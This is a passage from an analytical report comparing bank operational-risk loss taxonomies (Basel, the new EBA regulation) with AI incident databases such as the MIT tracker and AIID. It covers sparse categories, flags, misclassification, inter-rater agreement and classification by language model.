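System failures accounted for under 1% of losses by value, but this is weak evidence that they did little damage. The figure is low partly because the survey's rules required banks to leave out revenue they had failed to earn, and lost business may be much of the cost when a payment system goes down for a day. Banks may also have filed some system faults under execution.

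The shares also depend on whether one bank's small frauds are counted. The bank had reported about 35,000 of them in its retail business, together worth over €80 million, and the Basel Committee left them out because it wasn't sure how to interpret them. Including them would raise external fraud from 36% of events to about 72% and lower execution from 42% to about 18%. By value, external fraud would rise only from about 20% to 23%.

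### Too few events in too many cells

Narrower categories are more uniform, but each has fewer cases. In the 56-cell grid, two cells, external fraud and execution errors, both in retail banking, held more than half of all events. Another 22 cells had fewer than 20 events each, and one of those was empty. Excluding losses under €10,000 raises the number of cells with fewer than 20 events to 27, nearly half the grid.

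Small counts are unstable even when the underlying risk hasn't changed. If events happen independently, a count of *n* typically varies by about the square root of *n* from one period to the next, so a count of 100 will often move by 10% and a count of four by 50%. The average size of a loss is even less stable, because one huge loss can dominate it. To set gamma, the Committee had planned to estimate extreme losses, such as the 99th percentile, for every cell, but corporate finance had only one system failure in the data.

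A cell with few events can still account for large losses. Corporate finance had only 15 events under clients, products and business practices, but they cost €131 million, or 5% of all the losses in the survey. If the Committee had merged that cell with its neighbours to get a larger count, it would have hidden one of the most expensive problems in the data.

### The same test on AI incidents

The MIT domain taxonomy is a convenient comparison because, like Basel's, it has seven top-level categories. The AI Incident Database publishes counts for 988 incidents that a language model sorted into this taxonomy, as Mylius (2025) explains in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. The site lists only the five largest domains and subdomains. Since each incident has one domain, subtracting the five domain counts from the total gives a combined figure for the other two.

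| MIT domain | Incidents | Share | Subdomains among the five largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 | 29% | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation (193); disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale (84) |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 261 | 26% | Lack of capability or robustness (253) |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 219 | 22% | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation (115) |
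| Misinformation | 109 | 11% | False or misleading information (105) |
| Privacy and security | 76 | 8% | None |
| Human-computer interaction, and socioeconomic and environmental harms | 40 | 4% | None |

The incidents were spread more evenly across the top-level domains than the banks' losses were across their categories, but at least 12 of the 23 subdomains at the time of this count (there are now 24) had fewer than 20 incidents. Four of those 12 are in the domain for system failures, where all the subdomains except "lack of capability or robustness" had eight incidents combined. One in misinformation had four and one in misuse had six. The two smallest domains had 40 incidents across eight subdomains, so at least six of those subdomains had fewer than 20.

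The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* has since grown, but lack of capability or robustness still accounts for the overwhelming majority of incidents in its domain, and no year has had more than three socioeconomic and environmental incidents.

Adding a second dimension, as Basel did, would spread the incidents much more thinly. Sorting the 988 incidents by seven domains and eight industries would leave an average of fewer than 18 per cell. The first bank survey had nearly 28 times as many events, and large parts of its grid were still almost empty. Narrow categories are also harder to check. When the MIT AI Risk Initiative compared language models with human experts on ten incidents, four of the seven domains had only one test case each.

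The counts suggest that the MIT taxonomy makes fine distinctions in some of the wrong places, though this is an inference from the figures and not a published criticism. Its five subdomains for system failures achieve little because 97% of the cases fall into one of them. That subdomain could include both a self-driving car that misses a pedestrian and a translation tool that garbles a contract. The subdomain for fraud and scams is just as mixed. Its definition covers students who plagiarise with AI, criminals who impersonate somebody for money, and people who make humiliating sexual images of others. These have different victims and call for different responses. The subdomain has 193 incidents, so splitting it three ways would still leave an average of more than 60 in each part.

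The case for merging the sparse subdomains is weaker. The MIT researchers built the taxonomy to catalogue risks, including some that may hardly have occurred yet, such as an AI system that pursues its own goals against people's wishes. If such a case happens, it should be easy to find, like the 15 costly events in corporate finance. A database can keep a rare category and publish trends only for the larger groups. A low count may also reflect the type of harm. When AI slowly pushes down wages in an occupation, there may never be an event for a newspaper to report.

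### Whether to include "other"

The MIT domain taxonomy, like Basel's list, has no "other" category at the top level. A new kind of incident has to go into the nearest domain, and "lack of capability or robustness" is broad enough to take almost any malfunction. It may therefore be absorbing cases that are hard to classify, much as the execution category seems to in banks.

The usual objection to "other" is that busy staff will use it to avoid thinking. The MIT causal taxonomy, which offers the option, provides some evidence on this. For the same 988 incidents, the language model chose "other" eight times for who or what caused the incident, eight times for its timing and 12 times for intent. Each is about 1%, compared with 21% of the risks that Slattery and colleagues coded. Incident reports describe specific events, so they are probably easier to classify than abstract risks. The language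 model may also have been biased towards definite answers, so the low figure doesn't show how human volunteers would behave.

"Other" causes more trouble when it has several meanings. In the causal taxonomy, it covers cases that fit neither answer, unclear cases and joint cases. The first bank survey had a similar problem with money recovered after a loss. The Basel Committee hadn't told banks how to mark missing information, so a blank could mean that a bank had recovered nothing or that it didn't know. More than a quarter of the events had no usable recovery figure.

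An AI database could avoid this by offering "none of these" and "not enough information" as separate choices, since only the first suggests that the list lacks a category. Editors could read the "none of these" records every year and create a new category when several resemble one another. The pre-transformer taxonomy that Sidhu and colleagues criticise at least has an "other" category, where incidents it didn't anticipate would collect. On a list without one, those incidents would end up in the broadest category.

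## Revising categories and adding flags

Adding a category for a new kind of incident makes later counts harder to compare with earlier ones. Suppose a bank records 100 external frauds a year, 30 of them cyber-attacks, and then creates a separate category for cyber-attacks. The next year it records 70 external frauds, although outsiders defrauded it just as often. If the bank never changes its list, it keeps a consistent record of external fraud but can't see how much of it comes from cyber-attacks.

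The Basel Committee did not change its event types for more than 20 years. In that time conduct, cyber and third-party risks came to dominate boardroom agendas, according to ORX's *EBA consults on new op risk loss taxonomy* (2024). Banks also outsourced more of their technology and relied more on models. In 2019 ORX issued a reference taxonomy with top-level categories for information security, third parties and models, for which Basel has no event types.

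A private list can adapt faster than an official one but doesn't replace it. Almost all banks record losses by the Basel event types, according to *Response to Consultation Paper on Draft Regulatory Technical Standards (RTS)* (2024), a personal submission to the EBA. A bank that prefers ORX's categories must therefore classify its losses twice or translate between the two lists.

### The European revision

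The EBA published its final draft of a new taxonomy in August 2025. The European Commission adopted it on 28 May 2026 as part of a longer regulation on operational risk. The EBA had objected to some of the Commission's changes to that regulation but supported the rest, including those to the taxonomy. The regulation came into force on 23 September 2026, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026), and applies directly in every EU member state.

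Some respondents to the EBA's consultation wanted it to change the seven event types, but the EBA kept them so that each would still match exactly one of Basel's. To build the 26 new Level 2 categories, it started with the categories that most of the industry already used and checked which event types each belonged to. It adopted the categories that fitted under only one event type, and split those that fitted under several into parts that each fitted under one.

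In the second step, the EBA used past losses to merge small categories until most held a meaningful share of either loss events or the money lost. It kept a few small ones because they mattered strategically or because it expected their losses to grow. It also assigned event types to industry categories that had none, and moved some that banks had placed inconsistently. Merging addresses the problem of sparse cells seen in Basel's early surveys, and the exceptions keep categories for risks that don't yet show up in past data.

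The regulation also has 15 flags, called attributes, which can overlap and need not be exhaustive. Eleven cover kinds of risk: two for legal risk, two for technology, and one each for models, third parties, business continuity, greenwashing, other environmental, social and governance risks, credit risk and market risk. The other four cover business lines, and every loss must have at least one of them. A European bank can flag each business line involved in a loss, whereas banks had to split the loss between lines in Basel's early surveys.

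According to the Commission, the Level 1 categories haven't changed, but their descriptions have. Basel's description of internal fraud includes deliberate rule-breaking, while the Commission's mentions only acts intended to defraud and misappropriate property. The Commission also dropped the words "unintentional or negligent" from the description of clients, products and business practices. If a bank's staff knowingly broke sanctions without defrauding anyone, the loss would have been internal fraud under Basel's wording. It now seems to belong with financial crime, under clients, products and business practices.

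The change in how outsourcing losses are classified creates a similar break. Basel had a Level 2 category for vendors and suppliers under execution. The EBA replaced it with the third-party flag and told banks to classify the loss by what happened. A cloud supplier's outage that a bank once filed under execution may now count as a system failure. A supervisor who compares data from before and after the revision should therefore expect some losses to have changed event type, although most probably haven't.

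For international banks, a European list also creates a second official standard. In its 2024 response to the EBA, based partly on a survey of its members, ORX reported that banks operating in several jurisdictions wanted a single taxonomy. Bankers made the same request in the Risk.net article *Bankers hope EBA op risk taxonomy will go global*. Sharif and Alexander (2026) report in *EBA supports global op risk taxonomy, but it won't happen soon* that the EBA supports the idea but other jurisdictions have different priorities. For now, banks can use ORX's October 2025 translation between its own list and the EBA's.

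### How cyber loss became a flag

The EBA's first draft, in June 2024, had a category for cyber-attacks under external fraud. It put cybersecurity losses with no outside attacker under IT failures. This division probably came from the EBA's method, which split any industry category that fitted several event types.

Some respondents objected that when a system goes down, it can be hard to tell an attack from a fault, so two banks might file similar losses under different event types. They also asked about denial-of-service attacks, in which attackers flood a website with traffic until it stops working. The attackers never get into the bank's systems, so it wasn't clear whether the category covered these attacks. The respondents suggested that a flag might be easier to use.

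The EBA agreed and removed the category. It also replaced the single technology flag with two, one for cyber-attacks and one for other technology risks. The cyber flag takes its definition from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on technology risk in finance. The flag covers malicious attempts to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset, or to access or use it without permission. A denial-of-service attack qualifies because it disables the website.

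Suppose a bank suffers three attacks in a year:

| What happened | Event type | Level 2 category | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders stole client data | External fraud | Data theft and manipulation | €2 million |
| A denial-of-service attack stopped online payments | Business disruption and system failures | Infrastructure and system failure | €1 million |
| An employee hacked the accounts system to steal from the bank | Internal fraud | Internal fraud committed against the institution | €3 million |

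The data theft category, the closest to a cybercrime category, contains only €2 million of these losses. A search for the cyber flag finds all €6 million. However, totals for different flags can't be added together, because if the outsiders got in through a supplier's software, the same €2 million would also appear under third-party risk.

A flag makes some mistakes easier to correct, although it doesn't make it easier to tell an attack from a fault. If a bank learns months later that hackers caused a crash, it can often leave the loss under system failures and change only the flag.

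DORA also gives supervisors a partial check on the flags. Financial firms must report major technology incidents, and the EBA expects a bank's cyber flags to be consistent with the incidents it reported as related to cybersecurity. The check doesn't cover smaller incidents, which firms have to record but don't have to report. DORA's reporting form also lets a firm choose several types for one incident, such as "cybersecurity related" and "system failure".

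### An AI credit model that gets it wrong

A bank's AI model overestimates the risk that some customers will not repay their loans, so the bank charges them too much interest and later pays them €400,000 in compensation. The classification of this loss depends on what went wrong. The Commission tells banks to choose the most relevant category if a loss fits several, and this example assumes that the bank chooses the category for the fault behind the wrong estimates.

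| What went wrong | Level 2 category | Event type | Model risk flag | "Legal risk – misconduct" flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The designers assumed that irregular income meant a high risk of default | Model methodology | Clients, products and business practices | Always | Always |
| A programmer entered monthly income where the model expected annual income | Model implementation and use | Execution, delivery and process management | Always | Never |
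| The bank applied a model for salaried employees to farmers | Model implementation and use | Execution, delivery and process management | Always | Never |
| Staff let customers' income records go out of date | Data management | Execution, delivery and process management | Optional | Never |

The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) sets the rules on flags. All four losses would also have the retail flag. If an outside technology firm had supplied the model, the bank would add the third-party risk and technology risk flags.

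"Model methodology" covers errors in the model itself, such as a wrong formula or a false assumption. "Model implementation and use" covers correct models installed badly or used in the wrong setting. The EBA kept them apart because one part of a bank usually designs models and another installs them. One respondent, in *Response to consultation on Regulatory Technical Standards on operational risk loss*, objected that "Model methodology" puts errors under an event type meant for conduct. As a result, an honest design mistake always gets a misconduct flag in the table.

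The distinction works best when a model is a formula that somebody can inspect, and is less clear when the model learned its rules from data. If the bank trained the model on years of unfair lending decisions, the fault could lie in the design or in the data. If the model was accurate when the bank built it but became unreliable after a recession, its assumptions may be wrong or the bank may be using it in the wrong context. Two analysts could reasonably choose different event types for the same loss.

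The Commission mentions AI only in its description of "model methodology", where it notes that an error caused by an AI component could fall under model risk. No flag is specific to AI. The model risk flag is a poor substitute because it also covers ordinary statistical models, and the annex limits it to the three categories in the table. The bank in the earlier refund example couldn't use it for its chatbot's mistake if it filed the loss under failure to fulfil duties to customers. It also couldn't use the flag for a fraud in which a criminal cloned a customer's voice.

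Suppose a bank has ten losses involving AI, of which three are model errors and seven are chatbot mistakes or voice-cloning frauds. It also has five losses from errors in conventional models. The model risk flag covers eight losses, only three of which involve AI, and misses the other seven AI losses.

Experts in the Risk.net article *New EBA taxonomy could help integrate emerging op risks* expected flags to help banks track risks such as AI and geopolitics. This could work, but neither has an official flag yet. The EBA lets banks use more detailed flags for environmental and social risks, and presumably a bank could create its own for AI. But other banks might define AI differently or not flag it at all, so their totals wouldn't be comparable.

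### What it costs to re-map old records

Old records are easy to convert when categories merge. Basel had separate Level 2 categories for employee relations and for diversity and discrimination. The EBA combined them into "inadequate employment practice", so a bank can update its records automatically. Splitting a category takes more work. Basel's "product flaws" now divides into badly designed products and faulty models, so someone has to read each old record to find out which applies, and the record may not include enough detail to tell.

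The Commission spared banks most of the work of reclassifying old losses. Banks must assign losses from January 2016 onwards to event types, but applying the new Level 2 categories and flags to past losses is voluntary and goes back only to January 2025. Supervisors will therefore not have a full ten years of Level 2 data until the end of 2034.

The EBA judged the cost of the new taxonomy to be negligible, but it relied on expert opinion and gave no estimate in euros. Respondents to the consultation expected the legal risk flags alone to require costly system changes without improving how they managed risk. The EBA replied that the transition might create costs but that it expected them to be temporary. That is plausible for the software but less so for flags that staff have to assign by hand, because that work continues with every new loss.

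AI taxonomies have changed more in a few years than Basel's event types did in 20. MIT's domain taxonomy has gained a subdomain, and MIT's incident tracker has moved from ten harm types to thirteen. Each incident has one subdomain, so a new subdomain can take incidents away from the others. But one incident can cause several kinds of harm, so a new harm type, like a new flag, can leave existing counts unchanged if it doesn't split an old type. In both cases, someone has to review earlier incidents, or the new category will seem to begin in the year MIT added it.

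At 20 minutes per incident, one person would need about 570 hours, or 14 working weeks, to reclassify the roughly 1,700 incidents in the AIID, and more than three years for the 19,660 incidents and hazards in the OECD's monitor. Language models can do this far faster. Researchers can also return to the evidence, because the news reports behind most AI incidents are public. This is an advantage over banks' loss data, where the only description of a loss may be a single line written years ago.

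If researchers use a language model to reclassify incidents, and change the model at the same time as the taxonomy, they can't tell which change caused a rise in one category. They could separate the two effects by having one model classify the same sample under both the old and new taxonomies.

Such a sample can also help when nobody wants to reclassify every earlier incident. Suppose that 40 of 100 recent incidents under MIT's fraud and scams subdomain involve humiliating sexual images. Researchers could estimate that 40% of the earlier incidents did too. But the estimate would be too high for the early years if such images had spread quickly, and rapid growth is often the reason for creating a new category.

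### Stable categories and changeable flags

The European approach is attractive for AI databases because technologies change faster than the things that go wrong. People committed fraud before voice cloning existed and will still commit it after criminals stop using voice cloning. A database could keep fraud as a permanent event category and add a flag for voice cloning. If the flag later became useless, editors could drop it and every incident would still have a category. Basel's broad event types have lasted for decades, which supports the use of permanent categories. There is much less evidence on adding and dropping flags, because the European flags have only just come into force.

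Flags need some stability too. The EBA proposed flags for large losses and for the ten largest, but dropped them because a loss could gain or lose its flag as the amounts changed. It also dropped a flag for pending losses, which was temporary by nature, and reduced five flags for environmental, social and governance risks to two.

The main weakness of flags is that staff apply them inconsistently. Every loss must have a category, so a blank is easy to spot, but a missing flag looks the same as a flag that doesn't apply. Suppose a bank suffers 100 cyber losses every year. In the first year its staff flag 50 of them, and after some training they flag 90. Recorded cyber losses rise by 80%, although the actual number hasn't changed. Early figures from the European flags could easily show similar false rises.

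Respondents warned the EBA that staff would have to assign many of the flags by hand, one event at a time. Staff can also misunderstand what a flag covers. Some respondents asked why a badly designed business continuity plan shouldn't count as a governance risk. The EBA replied that the governance flag doesn't refer to a bank's own internal governance, which many employees would probably not guess from its name.

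Assigning flags automatically makes them consistent but can make them redundant. Every loss under internal fraud or under clients, products and business practices gets the misconduct flag, and no other loss can have it, so the flag only gives a subtotal of two event types. Audits may be a better way to keep flags consistent when they require judgement. In August 2026 the EBA began consulting on rules for banks' risk management that cover data, taxonomy, validation and audit, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA consults on RTS on operational risk management framework* (2026).

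A database can also base a flag on something that staff can easily observe. Respondents complained that they couldn't tell whether climate change had caused a particular flood. In its final report, the EBA told banks to flag all losses from extreme weather, whether or not climate change was responsible. A bank could similarly flag every loss in a process that used an AI system. This would include some losses that had nothing to do with the AI, but staff would probably agree on the flag more often than on the question AIID editors ask, which is whether the harm would have happened without the AI.

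## Misclassification and disagreement between classifiers

Suppose a client's shares go missing because a bank employee typed the wrong account number. Filing the loss under external fraud would be an error, since no outsider took part, and a colleague could correct it. But two careful analysts might also disagree over whether the loss was a failure in the bank's duty to the client or an account error, and the rules may not settle who is right. A manager might also choose "account error" on purpose to keep the loss out of the bank's misconduct figures.

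These problems look the same in a database, but they need different remedies. Training reduces errors but can't help where the rules allow two categories. Neither training nor clearer rules will stop a manager who wants a particular result. Strictly speaking, misclassification means choosing a category other than the one the rules prescribe, so an analyst who picks either of two permitted categories hasn't misclassified anything.

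### Rules that allow two answers

The EBA's 2024 consultation is a good source of ambiguous cases, because respondents tested the draft taxonomy on losses they knew.

Some respondents to the EBA's draft asked where to put rogue trading, in which a trader makes unauthorised bets and usually hides them. The draft had an internal fraud category for "intentional mismarking", which means deliberately recording false values for trading positions, but they thought it might be too narrow. The EBA dropped that category and named rogue trading in two others, one for internal fraud against the bank and one for internal fraud against other people, such as clients. This settles the event type as internal fraud in most cases, but an analyst still has to decide who the victim was, and a trader who hides losses in a client's account may have defrauded both the client and the bank.

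A loss is harder to classify when a trader openly exceeds a limit in the hope of earning money for the bank. Internal fraud requires an intention to defraud and misappropriate property, which the trader may not have. The loss arguably belongs with breaches of trading rules, under clients, products and business practices. The market risk flag covers unauthorised positions above a trader's limit, so a supervisor could still search for the flag and find these losses in either category.

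The draft had separate categories for improper market practices and anti-competitive conduct, and benchmark rigging fitted both. A benchmark is a published figure, such as an interest rate, used to set payments in many contracts. If traders at several banks agree to submit false figures for it, they have manipulated a market and also formed a cartel. The EBA merged the two categories. Supervisors can no longer count cartels separately, but a separate count would have depended partly on which label each bank preferred.

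The merged category still excludes internal fraud, according to the EBA's comparison with the old Basel categories. A bank that regards its traders' conduct as fraud would therefore record it under a different event type from a bank that regards the same conduct as market abuse.

Lost client assets, as in the opening example, are the hardest of these cases to classify because the possible categories belong to different event types. Respondents pointed out that the draft's categories for client mistreatment, poor service after a sale and client account management could overlap. The EBA replied that it had streamlined the categories for clients, products and business practices. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) lists negligent loss of client assets under "client account mismanagement", which is part of execution,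 so the typical case probably belongs there. However, a bank that carelessly loses a client's shares has also failed in its duties to that client, and the regulation describes client mistreatment as such a failure.

Banks must assign each loss to the single most relevant category, but two banks may still choose different categories for the same kind of loss. Here the choice also determines whether the loss gets the misconduct flag.

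Merging two categories removes every disagreement over which one applies but loses some detail, whereas an explicit mention keeps both categories and settles only the case it names. The draft had also put improper marketing under execution, and similar failures in sales service under clients, products and business practices. A few respondents said staff would struggle to tell the two apart, so the EBA merged them under clients, products and business practices.

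### When the category depends on intent

The draft also put deliberate breaches of sanctions and money-laundering rules under internal fraud, and accidental ones under clients, products and business practices.

Respondents objected that when risk managers record a breach, they usually don't know whether it was deliberate, and may never find out. Staff would have to examine events one by one for compelling evidence. A loss could also change category when new evidence appeared, which would make the data less stable. Some respondents warned that banks could face significant legal risks if they had to classify their employees' actions as intentional or not.

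The EBA removed the distinction and put both kinds of breach in one category, financial crime. Intent now counts only where the bank can identify it objectively. If there is evidence of fraud, the loss goes under internal or external fraud, depending on who committed it. Similarly, tax evasion normally counts as a breach of regulations, but it becomes internal fraud if there is clear evidence that someone consciously broke the tax rules rather than interpreting them differently.

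This is more practical than asking staff to guess, but it makes the category depend on how much evidence a bank has collected. If the same scheme operates at two banks and only one investigates, that bank may record an internal fraud while the other records a breach of regulations. A supervisor who compares their internal fraud figures could wrongly conclude that staff at the bank that investigated are less honest.

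AI databases that classify by intent, as the MIT causal taxonomy does, face the same problem. Intent is obvious when a criminal clones somebody's voice to steal money, but much less so when a company's pricing algorithm overcharges poorer customers, because news reports may not reveal what the company knew. An AI database could adopt the EBA's standard and record intent only where the sources establish it.

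### When one category is more convenient

Banks have little reason to manipulate event types to save capital, since the Basel formula uses total losses regardless of type. But a department head may prefer to record a conduct failure as a processing error because the board will ask fewer questions about it. The legal concern that respondents raised gives banks another motive, since a claimant's lawyer might later use a record that classifies a loss as deliberate wrongdoing. A developer that has to report its own AI incidents would similarly have reason to blame user misuse rather than a fault in its system.

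There seem to be no published figures on how often banks do this. An auditor could look for signs of it by having independent reviewers classify a sample of losses again. If the reviewers move 12 losses from execution to clients, products and business practices, and 11 the other way, the errors look like ordinary confusion. If they move 20 in the first direction and three in the second, someone may have been keeping losses out of the misconduct figures. This pattern isn't proof, because a badly worded definition can also cause errors mostly in one direction, but it would justify a closer look at who classified those 20 losses.

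### What is known about errors in bank data

There appears to be no published study of how often banks assign losses to the wrong event type. The Risk.net article *Tall order* reports that banks vary in how they classify operational losses and that regulators are in no hurry to change this, but this variation doesn't show how often banks misclassify losses.

The closest research tests whether software can classify losses. Pakhchanyan, Fieberg and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning for categorization of operational risk events using textual description*, used the ÖffSchOR database of public loss cases, which already had Basel event types. They applied two standard methods that learn which words tend to go with which category, a support vector machine and a naive Bayes classifier. They found that software could assign losses to the seven event types at very low cost and with "satisfactory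 accuracy".

Accuracy here means agreement with the existing labels. If the people who built the database had regularly filed system faults under execution, the software would have learned to do the same, and the test would have counted its answers as correct. Still, the result suggests that written descriptions contain enough information to reproduce most of the labels. Pakhchanyan and colleagues propose that auditors and supervisors use the method to review banks' classifications. Auditors could start with the records where the software and the bank disagree, though a mismatch wouldn't prove that the bank was wrong.

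ORX's *Machine learning in operational risk* (2019) recommends similar tools for loss data that staff have categorized only partially or inconsistently. It draws on a working group of nine member banks and other financial firms. One firm had added fields to its loss records over the years, so older records lacked them. It used software to infer the root causes of losses from existing tags and written descriptions. ORX describes doing this by hand as slow and somewhat subjective.

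The quality checks in the ORX paper mainly look for duplicate entries and outliers, so they would miss many classification errors. An outlier check might flag a €50 million loss filed under workplace safety, but a €5,000 payment error filed as a system failure would look normal. ORX doesn't describe how it checks the categories in the loss data its members submit.

### Measuring agreement

When there is no list of correct answers, the usual approach is to have two people classify the same cases separately. Suppose two analysts sort 100 losses into two categories, "clients, products and business practices" ("clients" in the table) and "execution".

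| | Analyst B: clients | Analyst B: execution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A: clients | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Analyst A: execution | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The two classifiers agree on 84 losses, but they would often have agreed by chance, because each put 80% of the losses under execution and the other 20% under clients. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would have chosen execution 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and clients 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so they would have agreed 68% of the time.

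Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, so the analysts achieved half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less than that.

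Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare categories. If two analysts each put five of 100 losses in a category, and three of those losses are the same, they agree on 96% of all losses. Chance would give 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.58. A database that publishes raw agreement can therefore look reliable mainly because most of its cases are easy.

Kappa measures agreement between analysts, not accuracy. Two analysts with the same poor training could agree on every case and be wrong about many of them. Kappa also doesn't distinguish an analyst's error from an ambiguous rule. That requires showing the analysts the cases they disagreed on. If one of them concedes, the disagreement was probably due to an error, but if both still defend their answers after rereading the definitions, the definitions need to be clarified.

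### Why rare categories suffer most

Even a low error rate can distort the figures for a small category. Suppose a database has 1,000 events, 50 of which belong in one category. If classifiers put 20% of those 50 elsewhere and wrongly put 2% of the other 950 into the category, it will contain 59 events, 19 of which don't belong there.

| | Recorded in the category | Recorded elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
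| Truly in the category | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Truly elsewhere | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The database lists 59 events in this category, of which 19, or 32%, don't belong there. Yet 97% of all the records are correct about whether an event belongs, and kappa between the records and the truth is a respectable 0.72. The share of wrong entries is high because far more events fall outside the category than inside it. The database correctly includes 40 of the 50 events that belong (80%) and wrongly includes 19 of the 950 that don't (2%).

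Errors also distort trends. If the true number doubles from 50 to 100 while the total and the error rates stay the same, the recorded number rises by only 66%, from 59 to 98. If such events stop, the database still shows 20 a year.

An analyst who knows the error rates can correct the total:

true number = (recorded number − 0.02 × all events) / (0.80 − 0.02)

With 59 recorded events, this gives (59 − 20) / 0.78 = 50. But the correction is sensitive to small mistakes in the error rates. If the analyst assumes that 1% of other events are misclassified into the category when the real figure is 2%, the estimate is 62. Measuring such a low rate well requires checking a large random sample of events from outside the category, which few people think to do. The formula also doesn't show which 19 records are wrong, so anyone who reads the cases to learn from them will still spend a third of the time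 on the wrong ones.

The number of misclassified losses may not reflect the amount of money involved. A few very large losses make up much of the total value, so misclassifying one of them could matter more than misclassifying hundreds of small ones.

The same problem affects the two smallest MIT domains, which had only 40 of the 988 incidents between them. If the classifier had wrongly put 1% of the incidents from other domains there, nine or ten of those 40 wouldn't belong.

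### How AI incident editors described the problem in 2024

AI incidents were hard to classify even when people did all the classifying. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the AIID when it had just over 750 incidents. Annotators had applied the CSET harm taxonomy to 214 of them and the GMF taxonomy of technical failures to 188.

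Many of the difficulties came from missing evidence. The AIID had several entries for accidents involving the same models of self-driving car. One car may have braked unexpectedly on a motorway and another may have misread a stop sign, but reports often left out the technical details needed to tell such failures apart. Two annotators who disagree about the cause of such a crash may both be guessing. Bank staff can usually ask a colleague or check the payment system's records, whereas an AIID annotator often has only a newspaper article.

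Other incidents had no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch welfare fraud case, it was unclear when the faulty parts of the system came into use, and hard to decide when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. Paeth and colleagues considered incidents that harm society as a whole perhaps the most difficult to analyse and compare. For example, a recommendation system might spread misinformation among thousands of people without measurably injuring any one of them.

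They concluded that some uncertainty is unavoidable and that databases should record it. GMF's "known" and "potential" labels do this. They are better than forcing a definite answer because a reader can count the known causes separately.

A difference in rules between databases can be mistaken for an error. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, criticise the AIAAIC Repository for listing smog from gas turbines at a data centre owned by the AI company xAI. They argue that this was not an AI incident because no AI application caused the smog, and they object to an entry about industrial waste from a Microsoft data centre for the same reason. They have a strong case under the OECD's definition. But the AIAAIC also collects controversies and pays attention to environmental damage, so its editors may have applied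 their own rules correctly.

Agarwal and Nene also doubt whether a copyright lawsuit over the training of OpenAI's models fits the OECD's definition. The definition covers the development of AI systems and breaches of intellectual property law, but a lawsuit only alleges a breach, so readers could reasonably disagree about whether it fits.

### Classification by language model

Language models now do much of the work of classifying incidents, as in the MIT AI Incident Tracker. Mylius, who developed the tracker's classification tool, described it in 2025. Claude Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, first read the reports of an incident, summarised it, listed the harms, and chose the domain, subdomain and causal labels. In a separate step, the model rated the severity of each harm using only a structured list of the harms, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to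 wrong ratings. The tool stored a short justification for every decision and a rating of its confidence in the analysis of each incident.

Preliminary spot-checks at the time suggested that the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. Disagreement was more common in qualitative categories, which depend more on the wording of the reports. A few ratings were much further off, in some cases because the reports were inconsistent or had little detail. Mylius presented the tool as a proof of concept.

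The tool has changed since then. According to the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, the company Arcola AI now builds and runs the system, which rates 13 types of harm on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. An error of two levels therefore spans half the scale. The tracker's developers report that the tool agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two independent experts agree. They still expect some errors and advise readers to treat trends as indicative. The site gives no agreement figure, but an article on the validation is forthcoming.

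This is encouraging, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how often the experts agree with each other, which may not be very often. Comparing that rate with how often the tool matches the experts' consensus also makes the tool look slightly better than it is. Suppose two experts each choose correctly between two categories 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Both are right on 64% of incidents and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. If the experts' consensus is always correct, a tool that matches it 68% of the time is less accurate than either expert. In practice the gap may be small, and the tool may well match the consensus more often than this.

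The forthcoming article would be most useful if it reported kappa for each type of harm. In the tracker, "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so it is probably the right rating for most incidents in most categories. If two raters each choose "negligible" for 90% of incidents, they will agree at least 81% of the time by chance. The most severe ratings need a separate check because they are rare. If 10 of 1,600 incidents deserve the top rating for some type of harm, and the tool wrongly gives it to 1% of the rest, about 16 incidents will have the top rating by mistake, more than the 10 that deserve it.

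### Does automation remove disagreement?

Automation removes some kinds of disagreement, including those caused by fatigue, because software can apply the same instructions to every incident. This makes comparisons between years more reliable, provided that nobody changes the model or the instructions in between. However, a language model can give different answers when it classifies the same incident twice, so its consistency needs testing.

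However, when the rules allow two answers, using software to classify incidents mostly hides the disagreement. Suppose 100 incidents sit on the boundary between misinformation and system failure, and experts would label 60 as misinformation and 40 as system failure. A classifier biased towards misinformation might label all 100 that way. Its labels would be consistent, but its count of system failures would be 40 too low. With several human annotators, some individual biases would cancel out, but a single classifier repeats the same bias in every case.

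The tool's stored justifications make such leanings easier to find. Mylius reports that in most cases people could use them to understand what had gone wrong. This is an improvement on human annotators, who seldom write down their reasons for every label, but a wrong label can still come with a convincing justification.

Automation may also make self-serving misclassification less common, because bank managers who benefit from a low misconduct figure no longer choose the category. But they can still influence the descriptions that the software classifies. If a manager describes a mis-sold investment as a "documentation issue", the software may file it under execution. News reports about AI incidents are less exposed to this problem because the company involved doesn't write them, though reporters may repeat the company's explanation.

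A database's editors could also find ambiguous rules by having two different language models classify every incident, then reading the cases where the models differed. If most of these cases fell between misinformation and system failure, the editors could write a clearer rule for that boundary or merge the categories, as the EBA did after the question about benchmark rigging. If the differences were scattered across the taxonomy, thin reports or a weak classifier would be more likely causes. Models trained on similar text may also make the same mistakes, so editors would still need to check a random sample of the cases where the models agreed.

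## Boundary events

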